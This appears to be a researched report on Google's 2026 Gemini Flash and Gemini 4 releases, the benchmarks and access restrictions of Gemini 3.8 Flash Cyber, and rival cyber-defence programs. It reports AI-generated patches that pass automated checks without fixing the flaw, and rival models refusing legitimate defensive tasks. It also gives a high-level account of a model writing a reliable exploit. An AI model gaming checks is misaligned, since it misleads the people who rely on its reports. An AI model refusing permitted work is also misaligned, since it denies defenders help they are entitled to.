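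The figure covers all models Google sells through its APIs, so it doesn't show how much of the growth came from Flash. It also predates 3.6 Flash and its successors. Tokens are an imperfect measure of demand because agents read the same material many times. A customer who switches from a chatbot to an agent can use far more tokens without having more work to do.

Better evidence for the shortage came on 18 September, when Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, partly to maintain "sufficient capacity" for old and new applications. It told developers to start new projects on 3.8 Flash or 3.5 Flash-Lite.

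Google's public explanation was customer demand. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in July 2026* (2026) said that people building agents needed models that used fewer tokens, responded faster and worked more reliably. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called Flash the "sweet spot of performance and cost". Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reported that many companies were worried about their AI bills that summer. Google also had its own costs to consider, because its free cash flow had just turned negative and it was on track to spend $190 billion in 2026.

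Some customers still wanted a larger model. In *Where is Gemini 3.5 pro?*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, one user called the lack of a deeper reasoning model the most frustrating part of the delay. Another suggested that Google could host Kimi K3, a Chinese model, if it couldn't produce a decent Pro model.

### The case that Google had fallen behind

Rivals offered a less flattering explanation, that Google had fallen behind. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded to Google's July releases with "Gemini who?" and repeated the line in September, after Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 overtook all of Google's models on the Intelligence Index. Wang was promoting a competing product, but some Google employees agreed, including one who told Axios, "We're behind."

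Axios spoke to half a dozen current and former Google DeepMind employees. One, who had worked on training models, said that Google didn't prioritize coding agents because it was busy defending its search engine against ChatGPT. The lab had also lost prominent researchers, including Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, who went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper, who went to Anthropic.

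Some sources linked the low morale to Google's April deal with the Pentagon, and others linked it to a feeling that the company was a step behind. Google denied that morale was holding back its models. It said fewer of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accepted.

Bloomberg's sources also blamed Google's structure. DeepMind, Google Cloud and Android were each building AI coding tools, and many groups had a say in each model release because Google puts its models into products such as Search, Maps and YouTube. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro* gives a similar account. Google had also once restricted its engineers from using Gemini on its code, fearing that secrets would leak into training data. According to 杨, Google later relaxed the rule but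 had by then missed many chances to experiment.

On this view, Google released Flash models because those were the models it had ready. Thurrott's *Google Releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and Cyber Variant* made the point more mildly, noting that the three-week cycle gave Google more time to finish 3.5 Pro.

### What the arrival of Gemini 4 suggests

Google announced its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, four weeks after 3.8 Flash. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) said the model would be "rolling out soon". Selected cyber defenders got it first, and Google opened it to developers, businesses and paying consumers on 13 October. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described the release as an attempt to regain ground after months of delays and a leadership shake-up.

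Argon came out much earlier than some outsiders expected. FutureSearch's *When will Google ship the flagship version of Gemini 4* had put the most likely date around June 2027, with only a 10% chance of a release before 15 March. Argon was released five months before that March date.

Three more models followed within weeks. The prices in the table come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects Google's notes for developers.

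| Gemini 4 model | In the API since (2026) | Standard price per million tokens (input / output) | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 13 October | $4.00 / $20.00 | Complex coding, mathematics and science |
| Carbon | 10 November | $4.00 / $20.00 | The hardest work, including long tasks and cyber defence |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | $1.50 / $7.50 | Everyday tasks and agents |
| Neon | 18 November | $3.00 / $15.00 | Complex coding and analysis at a lower cost |

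Google seems never to have released 3.5 Pro. Its developer release notes go from the Flash models to Gemini 4 without listing 3.5 Pro. It is unclear whether Argon reused any of the work on that model.

In October, Google released an expensive flagship a month before the cheaper Hydrogen, the reverse of its order in May, even though computing power had been short in the summer. It evidently wanted a flagship on the market as soon as it had a good one, which suggests that it had not simply chosen to put small models first.

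These releases also weaken the argument about the cost of changing large models, at least as a full explanation. Carbon reached developers 28 days after Argon, at the same price, and *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as Google's strongest model. This suggests that Google could update its top model almost as quickly as Flash. But Google may have developed Argon and Carbon side by side, so the short gap is weak evidence of how long Carbon took.

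The best explanation is that Google had fallen behind and 3.5 Pro was not good enough to close the gap. The reports of discarded candidates fit this, as does Argon's large lead over 3.8 Flash on ARC-AGI-3. Argon belonged to a newly pre-trained generation, which may have brought gains that further work on the Gemini 3 models could not. The lower cost of improving Flash and the demand for it explain why Google had several Flash models to release in the meantime.

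Bureaucracy looks like a weaker explanation than it did in July, because Google released four Gemini 4 models in 36 days in the autumn while still having to fit its models into many products. The leadership changes may have helped. Before 3.8 Flash came out, Google had moved Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to a broader role across its parent company, Alphabet.

### What a three-week cycle means for customers

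A new model every three weeks creates work for the companies that use it. An insurer that uses 3.7 Flash to sort claims, for example, should test 3.8 on old claims and check the answers before switching, because a model that is better on average can still do worse on a particular form. Checking 500 claims at three minutes each would take 25 hours. Repeating this for every release would be a considerable burden, and Google's next model might arrive soon after the checks were finished.

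TNW points out that each new general-purpose model also means more work for Google in Europe, where the law requires it to provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy.

Customers could skip a release if Google kept the older model running. But Google promised on launch day to keep supporting 3.7 Flash, then began redirecting requests to 3.8 Flash 36 days later. The insurer in the example would have had a different model sorting its claims without having changed anything.

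| Retired model | Replacement | Entry in Google's release notes (2026) | Automatic switch | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 October | 8 October | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 November | 1 December | 29 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 December | 15 December | 14 days |

The release notes contain no earlier announcement, though Google may have warned users of 3.7 Flash through other channels. Customers who had stayed on the older 3.6 Flash didn't have to move. Google kept that model and redirected 3.5 Flash requests to it.

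Retiring a model can save computing capacity, because Google no longer has to reserve machines for it. But 3.8 Flash uses more tokens per task than 3.7 Flash, which would offset some of the saving. Google has not given its reason for ending support so soon.

An automatic switch can also break software. Developers moving from 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash have to replace a numerical limit on reasoning with an effort level, and can no longer use the settings that control how random the model's answers are. Releasebot lists these among several changes Google told developers to prepare for.

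### Where 3.8 Flash fits now

For about six weeks, 3.8 Flash was the best Gemini model that most people could get. Gemini 4 Hydrogen has since taken over its main job. Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it "our daily driver for agentic workflows" in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, much as Google had called Flash its workhorse. Google also made Hydrogen the default for its Antigravity Agent and published instructions for switching from 3.8 Flash.

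Google had not deprecated 3.8 Flash by 3 December, and it now uses the model to replace older ones. These include 2.5 Pro, a former flagship, so some customers who chose a Pro model now get a Flash model.

Once the introductory price ends, 3.8 Flash will cost as much per token as Hydrogen, so the main reason to stay on it will be to avoid another round of testing.

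## How well does Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber find and fix vulnerabilities?

In September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber was about as good as the best rival models at reproducing and patching known software flaws, and it seems to have cost less to run. But it failed more than half the tasks on the main outside test of patching. Most of the other evidence comes from Google.

### From a suspected flaw to a tested patch

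Flash Cyber works inside a harness called CodeMender to look for flaws such as a web shop program that never checks whether an invoice belongs to the customer who asks to view it.

Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* divides the work into finding, verifying and fixing. First, the model reads the code and identifies possible flaws. It might flag that the invoice page looks up an invoice by its number without checking who is logged in. A company can also skip this stage by giving CodeMender a list of suspected flaws from another scanner.

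The model may be wrong, because another part of the program may already make the check. CodeMender therefore builds the program and tests whether the flaw is real, which spares programmers a lot of false alarms. In the shop, it could create two test customers and see whether one can open the other's invoice.

The model then writes a patch, and CodeMender tests it. The second customer should now get an error message, while the first should still see the invoice. According to Expert Insights' *Google DeepMind Unveils AI Agent That Finds and Fixes Code Vulnerabilities*, CodeMender also has a critique tool that compares the old and new code to find accidental changes, so that the agent can correct a faulty patch. Developers review each patch before applying it themselves, as Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* explains.

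The agent runs on Google's servers, but a program on the customer's computer opens the files and runs the tests. The customer can confine those tests to a sandbox, an isolated space where faulty code can do little damage. Google Cloud says it receives only the relevant pieces of code, keeps them for at most seven days and never trains models on them.

Companies that Google has not vetted for Flash Cyber can still use CodeMender with ordinary Gemini models. Its default is Gemini 3.5 Flash.

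### Why many cheap calls can beat one expensive call

A model can closely examine only a small part of a large program in each call, so the price of a call limits how much code a defender can afford to check.

A hypothetical program has 1,000 parts, with 20 flaws spread evenly among them, and the budget for finding them is $500. An expensive model costs $5 per part and finds 60% of the flaws in the parts it reads. The budget covers 100 parts, which contain two flaws, so the model will find about one. A cheap model costs $1 per part and finds only 40%, but the budget covers 500 parts, which contain ten flaws, so it will find about four.

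Cheap calls also help with a smaller program, because the defender can check the same code repeatedly. If the program had only 100 parts, the $500 would pay for one reading by the expensive model or five by the cheap one. The expensive model would still find 60% of the flaws, while the cheap one would find 92% if its readings were independent of each other.

The advantage is smaller in practice than in these invented numbers, because repeated readings are not fully independent and more calls produce more false alarms for the verification stage to check.

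Google tested part of this idea on the previous model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) describes a trial on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, in which each model got the same fixed number of calls.

| Model | Unique confirmed issues in V8 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 |

Ten of the 55 issues were not found by either of the other models. Popa and Flynn also report that 3.5 Flash Cyber kept finding new vulnerabilities as the number of calls rose, while weaker models can get stuck finding the same one repeatedly.

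This trial only partly supports the argument for Flash Cyber. Google gave both models the same number of calls rather than the same budget, so the trial shows that 3.5 Flash Cyber found more vulnerabilities per call. If its calls also cost less than Opus 4.6's, its lead would have been larger at equal cost. But Opus 4.6 was already an old model by July, so the trial does not show how 3.5 Flash Cyber compared with the best models available then.

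Low cost also makes it practical to check new code all the time. An expensive model could do the same job, but the higher cost would recur every day. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), an account by the Chrome security team, AI tools including CodeMender check all changes to Chrome every 24 hours. In May, this stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users.

### The results Google published for 3.8 Flash Cyber

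| Result | Compared with | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| 86.2% on CyberGym | 85.6% for GPT-5.5 Cyber | Google |
| 71.0% on an internal test in 20 programming languages | 58.9% for Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google |
| 47.2% on CWE-Bench | 47.8% for the leading model | Google reported the scores; Collinear AI runs the test |
| 2.6 times more correct patches for Chrome | The best commercial models | Google's Chrome security team |
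| 7.5% to 9.7% higher recall | Leading frontier models | Wiz, which Google owns |
| A critical flaw found in under two hours | Months, by Google's estimate | Google's Cloud Vulnerability Research team |

#### CyberGym gives the model a hint

*CyberGym*, a research benchmark, contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. In its main task, an agent receives a program's code and a written description of a flaw, and must produce a test that triggers the flaw.

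The description makes this much easier than finding a flaw from scratch. In the web shop example, the agent would be told that the invoice page doesn't check who is requesting an invoice. CyberGym is therefore closer to a test of CodeMender's second stage, verification, than of its first, although Google and others present it as a test of discovery.

The best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks when the researchers introduced the benchmark. According to Zeeb, Flash Cyber scored 86.2%, ahead of GPT-5.5 Cyber (85.6%), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (83.8%), GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%) and 3.5 Flash Cyber (77.5%).

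The 0.6-point lead over GPT-5.5 Cyber is too small to show which model is better. On the full set, it would be nine flaws out of 1,507, and chance alone could produce that gap. The 9-point gain over 3.5 Flash Cyber is much stronger evidence of improvement, especially if Google tested both models in the same way.

Comparisons between companies are even weaker, because each company tends to use its own harness. Tech Jacks Solutions found in April that one chart of CyberGym scores compared Anthropic's models, which Anthropic had run on all 1,507 tasks in its own harness, with models that had attempted 300 tasks in the researchers' harness. In June, LLM Stats listed CyberGym scores for seven models, all reported by the models' developers and not independently verified.

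Google's harness, CodeMender, may have raised the model's score. Popa and Flynn disclose that in July, CodeMender called 3.5 Flash Cyber up to five times before submitting one final report, and that Google took rivals' scores from the rivals' own announcements. A report built from five calls can still count as a first attempt. If Google did the same in September, the 86.2% measures the model and CodeMender together. That is useful to someone who plans to use both, but it doesn't show that the model alone is better than GPT-5.5 Cyber.

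CyberGym consists of known flaws in real projects, and some of them may also resemble Google's training data. Google runs OSS-Fuzz, which automatically tests open-source software, and maintains a database of more than 700,000 open-source vulnerabilities. Popa and Flynn say that both help Google choose good examples for its security models. Those examples could include flaws from CyberGym unless Google removed the duplicates.

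CyberGym scores are now bunching near the top, as DeepSWE scores are. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a paper on another developer's model, reported 84.5% in October.

#### The test in 20 languages

Because CyberGym covers only C and C++, Google built its own test of vulnerability discovery in 20 programming languages. A defender is more likely to need this breadth, since a typical company's software may combine Java, Python, JavaScript and several other languages.

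3.8 Flash Cyber succeeded on 71.0% of the tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google's general model from August, succeeded on 58.9%, and 3.5 Flash Cyber, its specialist security model from July, succeeded on 46.6%. Progress in the underlying Flash models evidently mattered more than specialisation between July and August.

For the same reason, it is hard to say how much specialisation improved 3.8 Flash Cyber. The natural comparison is with the ordinary 3.8 Flash, which shares its core, but Zeeb's transcription of the chart includes only the three models above. The result is good evidence that Google's security models improved quickly, but without rival models in the transcription, it can't show whether they were better than other companies'.

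Google also chose the tasks and trained the model. The tasks are private, so outsiders cannot check how similar the test was to the training.

#### CWE-Bench and the patches that failed

The CWE-Bench result is the most useful of the six, because an outside company runs the benchmark and it tests whether a model can repair flaws. The benchmark is named after the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of software flaw kept by the American non-profit MITRE. A missing permission check, as in the web shop, is one such type.

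Collinear AI launched the benchmark on the same day Google released its models. The first version has 100 tasks covering 54 types of weakness, according to Collinear AI (2026). Collinear keeps the tasks private and designs them so that an agent can't pass by repeating a published fix.

In one task, agents had to fix a program that didn't properly cancel users' login credentials. Three of four leading agents repaired the places described in public reports of the flaw but missed a new place where Collinear had introduced the same weakness, so they received no credit. A programmer could make the same mistake in the web shop by protecting the page that displays an invoice but not the link that downloads it.

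Flash Cyber passed 47.2% of the time on its first attempt, compared with 47.8% for the leading model. Collinear names Claude Fable 5 as the leader but reports a slightly different score for it, 47% at maximum reasoning. With only 100 tasks, a gap of less than a point is effectively a tie.

The two models passed about equally often, but by Zeeb's reading of Google's chart, the leading model cost about three times as much per attempt as Flash Cyber. Each successful patch from Flash Cyber therefore cost about a third as much as one from the leading model. Collinear AI also lists Flash Cyber, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models with the best trade-off between performance and cost.

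At least one model solved 82 of the 100 tasks, but the best single model solved fewer than half on its first attempt. A defender could therefore fix more vulnerabilities by trying several models and testing each patch.

Collinear is independent of Google, but it sells tests and training material to AI developers, so it benefits when they take its benchmark seriously. That interest gives it little reason to favour Flash Cyber over Fable 5, so the tie between them is probably sound.

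### When a patch passes the test but leaves the flaw

Every patching score depends on how the tester decides whether a patch is correct. The simplest method is to check that the original demonstration of the flaw no longer works. In the web shop, a patch that blocked only the two test customers would pass that check but leave other customers unprotected.

*PatchBench* (2026), an article by Shen, Li and colleagues about a benchmark of the same name, reports that this simple method inflates success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average. At that rate, an agent that appears to fix 60% of flaws would really fix about 33%. About one in four of the agents' fixes reproduced a patch a human developer had already published, so the agent may have remembered the answer instead of working it out.

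A study by the security company 1Password found similar problems. Its researchers generated 6,080 patches for six real vulnerabilities, using ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. According to noze's *Model-generated patches*, the results were:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and left the program's behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
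| Failed or introduced a new vulnerability | 53.9% |

More than a third of the successful patches blocked the demonstration without removing the underlying cause. The study covered only six vulnerabilities, and other flaws might be easier to fix. It also didn't test Flash Cyber or CodeMender, whose extra checks are meant to catch such mistakes.

But more automatic checks may not be enough. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* has a separate category for patches that pass every automated check but don't fix the flaw. The team had to identify them by hand, which took so much effort that it ran each setup only once.

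CWE-Bench's private tasks and new variations guard against some of these problems. The Chrome result depends heavily on what Google's security team counted as a correct patch.

### Results from inside Google

#### Chrome

Google's Chrome team found that Flash Cyber produced 2.6 times more correct patches than the best commercial models, which Google describes as much larger. The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying counts, because it could mean 78 correct patches against 30 or 13 against 5, and the smaller counts would be far less reliable.

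Refusals could also explain some of the gap. When Google tested 3.5 Flash Cyber on new changes to Chrome's code, it left out every rival newer than Opus 4.6 because their safeguards made them refuse the tasks, according to Popa and Flynn. Suppose Flash Cyber patches 78 of 100 flaws and a rival could patch 60 but refuses half of those. The rival patches 30, so Flash Cyber patches 2.6 times as many. Without the refusals, it would patch 1.3 times as many.

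There is no evidence that this happened in the September patching test, and models may be more willing to repair flaws than to look for them. A refusal is a real disadvantage for a defender who has access only to the rival's public version, but it reflects how the rival's developer set its safeguards rather than how well the model understands code. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber would be a fairer comparison because it is also a specialist security model.

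The Chrome team's wider use of AI is good evidence that it can help fix security bugs. According to Google, the team fixed 1,072 of them in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. A fixing agent proposes several patches, a critic agent assesses them, and other agents help write tests before a developer reviews the result. But the team published these figures in July, before 3.8 Flash Cyber existed, and its system for finding flaws also used models from outside Google.

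An earlier model may have been the first to find a 13-year-old flaw in Chrome that was later credited to 3.8 Flash Cyber. In *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents*, Plumb (2026) says 3.8 Flash Cyber found the flaw, citing a video by Chrome's engineering director, Doug Turner. But the Chrome team's July account describes what is probably the same flaw, more than 13 years old, which the team found with Gemini in early 2026.

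#### Wiz and Google Cloud

Wiz, a cloud security company that Google bought earlier in 2026, tested Flash Cyber on its internal benchmark for penetration testing, in which security specialists probe a system with its owner's permission. Flash Cyber had 7.5% to 9.7% higher recall than leading frontier models and cost 2.3 to 5.2 times less.

Recall is the share of existing flaws that a model finds. Plumb gives the improvement in recall as a percentage, while Zeeb gives it in percentage points. If a rival model finds 60 of 100 flaws, a 7.5% improvement would mean finding 64 or 65, and a 7.5-point improvement would mean finding 67 or 68. The gain is modest either way, so the lower cost matters more.

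High recall can come with many false alarms. A model that flagged every line of code as dangerous would have perfect recall but be useless. To judge the result, a security team would also need to know what share of Flash Cyber's warnings were correct.

Google's Cloud Vulnerability Research team used Flash Cyber to find what Google calls a "critical foundational vulnerability" in less than two hours. Google says this kind of research usually takes months. One success doesn't show how often similar searches with the model find nothing.

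It is also weak evidence of progress since the previous model. In July, Popa and Flynn reported that the same team had used 3.5 Flash Cyber to find serious flaws in two hours. The speed was therefore not new, though the flaws may have differed in difficulty.

### Finding more flaws creates more work

Patching matters more now because people and AI systems are finding flaws quickly. By March 2026, Chrome's team had received more bug reports than in all of 2025. A person traditionally needed between 5 and more than 30 minutes to assess each report. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 reports would take 250 hours to assess, before any work on fixes.

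Volunteers who maintain open-source software have even less time. Google's *From finding to fixing* describes how the company has connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz so that these maintainers receive a proposed patch along with the report of a flaw. This may save them little time if they have to reject half the patches.

A faster model can shorten the time it takes to find and fix a vulnerability, but a patch doesn't protect users until they install it. Chrome's code is public, so attackers can study a fix before most users have it. Google says that a fix typically takes weeks to reach the main version of Chrome, and that waiting for users to restart the browser can add a lot to the delay. The company is moving to more frequent updates and working on patches that don't require a restart.

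### Outside evidence since September

TNW pointed out on launch day that Google had measured the Chrome and two-hour results itself. Outsiders can't repeat those tests, Wiz's test or the test in 20 languages. Vetted organisations could rerun CyberGym with Flash Cyber, and Collinear can rerun CWE-Bench, but anyone else would first need access to the model.

Later tests mostly cover general-purpose models. Flash Cyber was not among the top four models on 5 November in Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), an independent test of finding and patching flaws. Those four included GPT-6 Sol (78.0%), Gemini 4 Argon (77.9%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (76.3%).

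In those results, GPT-6 Sol and Argon also scored almost the same, but GPT-6 Sol cost $1.34 per test and Argon cost $5.11. This shows that Google's rivals can offer strong security models cheaply too, which makes it less clear that Google has a cost advantage in security work. The comparison doesn't settle whether Flash Cyber is still good value, because Argon is a flagship and Flash Cyber is built on a cheaper model.

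General models now score much higher on CWE-Bench as well. Google DeepMind lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 71%, GPT-6 Astra at 68% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 58%. Some of the rise since September may come from changes to the test. These scores are probably from version 2 of the benchmark, because a second Google DeepMind table specifies that version and gives Claude Opus 5.5 almost the same score as the first table does. Flash Cyber's 47.2% came from version 1, so it is not directly comparable.

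Research on a rival program suggests a better way to measure the benefit to defenders. In April, Anthropic gave selected large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that access led companies to disclose more vulnerabilities, with no detectable drop in quality or in the speed of fixes. A similar study of Flash Cyber could measure how many flaws its users fixed, how long the repairs took and how many patches later failed.

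## Who may use Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and why is it restricted?

Google offers Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and maintainers of widely used software, if they pass its checks. It restricts the model because attackers could use it too, and early access gives defenders time to repair their systems first. It is uncertain how much time they gain. Critics also object that a private company is choosing who gets access.

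### Where the "government-only" label came from

The description of who may use the model dates from its predecessor, 3.5 Flash Cyber. When Google introduced that model on 21 July, Popa and Flynn wrote that a pilot would make it "exclusively available to governments and trusted partners". Tolomia's *Google is launching three new AI models* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Google expands Gemini with cheaper models and a bug-hunter* (2026) both mentioned the partners. By September, some headlines, including TNW's, mentioned only governments, although the TNW article also mentioned trusted testers.

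Google was more specific in September about who the partners could be. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, lists three groups that get access first:

- governments and national cyber authorities
- operators of critical infrastructure in healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance
- "core technology platforms", whose software many other products depend on

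In its launch announcement, Google calls the third group "software maintainers", which sounds broader. A large database company fits both descriptions, but a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used open-source project fits only "software maintainers". It is unclear whether Google meant to include such volunteers.

The Fairwind Program had more than 650 partners at launch. SiliconANGLE names Snowflake, CrowdStrike and Datadog, all private-sector software companies. Fewer than 650 partners may have been able to use Flash Cyber, because Google says that only "a set of" them get its cyber models.

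### The conditions for getting in

An organisation applies through its Google Cloud account team, so it must already be a Google customer. Google then runs a background check on the applicant's security history and ethical conduct, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

A partner may give access only to its internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. For example, a hospital group's security staff could use the model, but its booking-system programmers could not. The partner must also track which employees use the model and what they do with it.

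Each user needs an individual login with phishing-resistant authentication. With ordinary two-step sign-in, an attacker can use a fake website to trick someone into typing the code from their phone, then enter that code on the real site. A hardware security key prevents this because it only works with the real site's address.

Partners cannot share, redistribute or sell access. Google also limits dual-use work, which uses the same methods for defence and attack. Partners may run authorised simulations of attacks, analyse malicious software, and reverse engineer programs, which means working out how they function without their original code, but only for defence or academic research. For example, a bank's team could attack a copy of the bank's own payment system, but not a competitor's.

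These rules should work fairly well against stolen passwords and rogue employees. They offer less protection against a partner organisation that itself wants to misuse the model, because the partner does its own tracking. Google runs the model on its own servers, so it could cut off such a partner, but it would have to notice the misuse first.

### What other Google Cloud customers get

Any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with publicly available models. Google also sells them AI Threat Defense, a security offering against AI-driven attacks. *Introducing Google AI Threat Defense to help you outpace the adversary* (deSouza, 2026) announced it in May.

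On Google's own test in 20 programming languages, the public 3.7 Flash found about five-sixths as many vulnerabilities as Flash Cyber. Safeguards may be a bigger difference between the two kinds of access, because CodeMender often has to trigger a flaw to prove it is real, and a public model may refuse to write the code for that.

CodeMender was still in preview in early November, when Google added human checks before the tool writes files or runs commands on the customer's computer. *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that customers can also limit a scan to files changed since the last one. That should make regular scans much cheaper, including for customers outside the program.

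### The case for restricting it

Google's main argument for restricting access is that a model that can find a flaw can usually help someone exploit it. In Google's own tests in July, 3.5 Flash Cyber found a memory flaw in one of the company's sensitive services and wrote an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break in. According to Popa and Flynn, the exploit was completely reliable and got around two standard defences. One shuffles the parts of a program in memory so that an attacker can't predict where they are. The other stops the computer from running code stored in memory that a program can write to. A criminal with the same model might have done this to somebody else's service.

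Google prioritized patching over exploitation when it developed 3.8 Flash Cyber, but this only partly solves the problem of misuse, since attackers can also use a good description of what needs patching to learn where to look.

The second part of the argument is that attackers will eventually have models this good, so Google wants defenders to have them first. Flynn calls the period in between an "adaptation window".

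Suppose a power company has 500 serious flaws in its software and can fix five a day. If attackers get an equally good model after 30 days, 350 flaws will be left. If they get it after 90 days, only 50 will be left. But if the company can fix 15 a day, only 50 will be left after 30 days. In this invented example, tripling the speed of repair helps as much as tripling the head start.

In practice, repairing flaws seems to be slower than finding them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck, now that models can find so many. That supports Google's decision to offer Flash Cyber together with CodeMender. Thales, a French defence company in the Fairwind Program, has said that CodeMender could cut the time needed to discover vulnerabilities by more than 95%, but this was an early estimate and is weak evidence about repair time.

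On 27 August, more than 100 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, published an open letter warning that the "defenders' window" was closing. They asked AI companies to provide "responsible model access" and governments to fund protection for essential services that lack staff or money (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*). Several signatories sell security products, so they stood to gain from a surge in spending. The best evidence that early access helps is still the study of Claude Mythos Preview, in which companies with access disclosed more vulnerabilities.

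### A company decides who gets protected

In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new source of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced models. Google now does this too, through the Fairwind Program. It has a commercial interest in who gets access because it owns the security company Wiz, and it could in principle keep a strong model from Wiz's competitors. One of those competitors, CrowdStrike, is a member of the program, which suggests that Google has not excluded them as a general policy.

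*Google bawi się w Departament Stanu* (2026), a column in the Polish technology magazine iMagazine, is more concerned with who gets access than with who is denied it. The columnist compares Flash Cyber with Pegasus, phone spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sold to approved governments for use against terrorists and drug cartels. Some of those governments used it to spy on journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians, including in Poland. The columnist also complains of not knowing who Google's 650 partners are.

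The comparison with NSO is a little unfair, because NSO built Pegasus for spying, while Google trained Flash Cyber mainly to find and fix flaws. Google can also reply that someone has to choose who gets the model, unless everybody or nobody does. That argument supports selecting users more strongly than it supports keeping the selections private. Some security agencies may not want Google to name them, but it could still publish the number of partners by country and sector, and the number of applicants it has turned down, without helping attackers.

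### Governments may come to depend on it

The same columnist argues that governments are giving a technology company the keys to their infrastructure, since only the company really understands the tool.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was not included when Anthropic began Project Glasswing, its program for vetted defenders, in April. It got access on 1 June after weeks of negotiation, according to SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*. This is a software firm's blog post, which is not a strong source for diplomatic negotiations. But it makes a reasonable point that no EU law obliged Anthropic to let the agency in, so a public body had to persuade a private company that it was secure enough.

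Governments do have some choice, because at least three companies (Google, Anthropic and OpenAI) now run such schemes. A government that leaves a scheme also keeps the patches it already has. However, all three companies are American, so a European government that divides its work among them still depends on suppliers in one foreign country.

Even the Polish columnist concedes that there is practically no alternative to such tools if attackers start using autonomous AI agents. I think refusing them is riskier than depending on them, but a government can reduce the risk of dependence by keeping enough skilled staff to check the patches and to manage for a while without the model.

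### Small organisations and independent researchers

The terms suit organisations that have a Google Cloud contract and their own security team. Many essential services have no such team, and Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) points out that they have long lacked the budget, staff and time for security.

Access alone might not help them much. iMagazine gives the imagined example of a hospital IT worker who spends the day resetting passwords and fixing printers, and who now has a model that can patch the core of an operating system. A hospital like that needs skilled people first. Google's charitable arm has put $36 million into 35 cyber clinics, which give free, hands-on help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and local utilities. With about 36 organisations per clinic, each probably gets little help, and the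 clinics do not serve other countries.

Independent researchers have a stronger complaint, because they often find flaws that a company's own staff have missed, yet a person working alone fits none of Google's three groups. OpenAI accepts individuals, though Google could argue that they are harder to vet than organisations. OpenAI says applicants must be at least 18 and that its checks for individuals cover identity verification and hardware security keys.

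Vetting individuals can also go wrong. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user describes losing access after more than a month because of a technical fault. A new check then found the user ineligible, and support staff said they could not change the result. One complaint doesn't show how common such problems are, but any vetting scheme needs a way to correct mistakes.

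### Open-weight models and the length of the head start

An open-weight model's parameters are public, so anyone can run it on their own computers and try to remove its safeguards. Once such a model matches Flash Cyber's cybersecurity capabilities, Google's restrictions will no longer keep those capabilities from attackers.

Flynn wrote in September that smaller open-weight models might struggle to repair complex vulnerabilities. That is only partly reassuring, because attackers don't need to repair vulnerabilities. Other developers were catching up in their ability to find flaws. By October, the paper on IQuest-Q1 reported a CyberGym score within 2 points of Flash Cyber's.

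Restriction can still be worthwhile if it only delays attackers, because once a defender fixes a flaw, no attacker can exploit it, whichever model they use. But when the delay is short, slow vetting can use up much of it. If Google had a six-month lead and took two months to approve a water company, the company would lose a third of its head start. So this objection is a better argument for admitting careful defenders quickly than for releasing the model to everyone.

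### How Anthropic's and OpenAI's schemes compared

Google was the last of the three companies to set up a large program. The table shows the programs as of early September 2026.

| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scheme | Fairwind Program | Project Glasswing | Daybreak |
| Most restricted cyber model | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Claude Mythos 5 | A specialised model for the Daybreak Red tier |
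| Who could get in | Governments, infrastructure operators, software maintainers | Selected organisations and the US government | Approved organisations and individuals |
| Stated size | More than 650 partners | A small first group, then about 150 more organisations | 2,000 organisations and workspaces |
| Access through other companies | Partners may not share or sell access | Planned for partners' security tools | Through partners' products and services |
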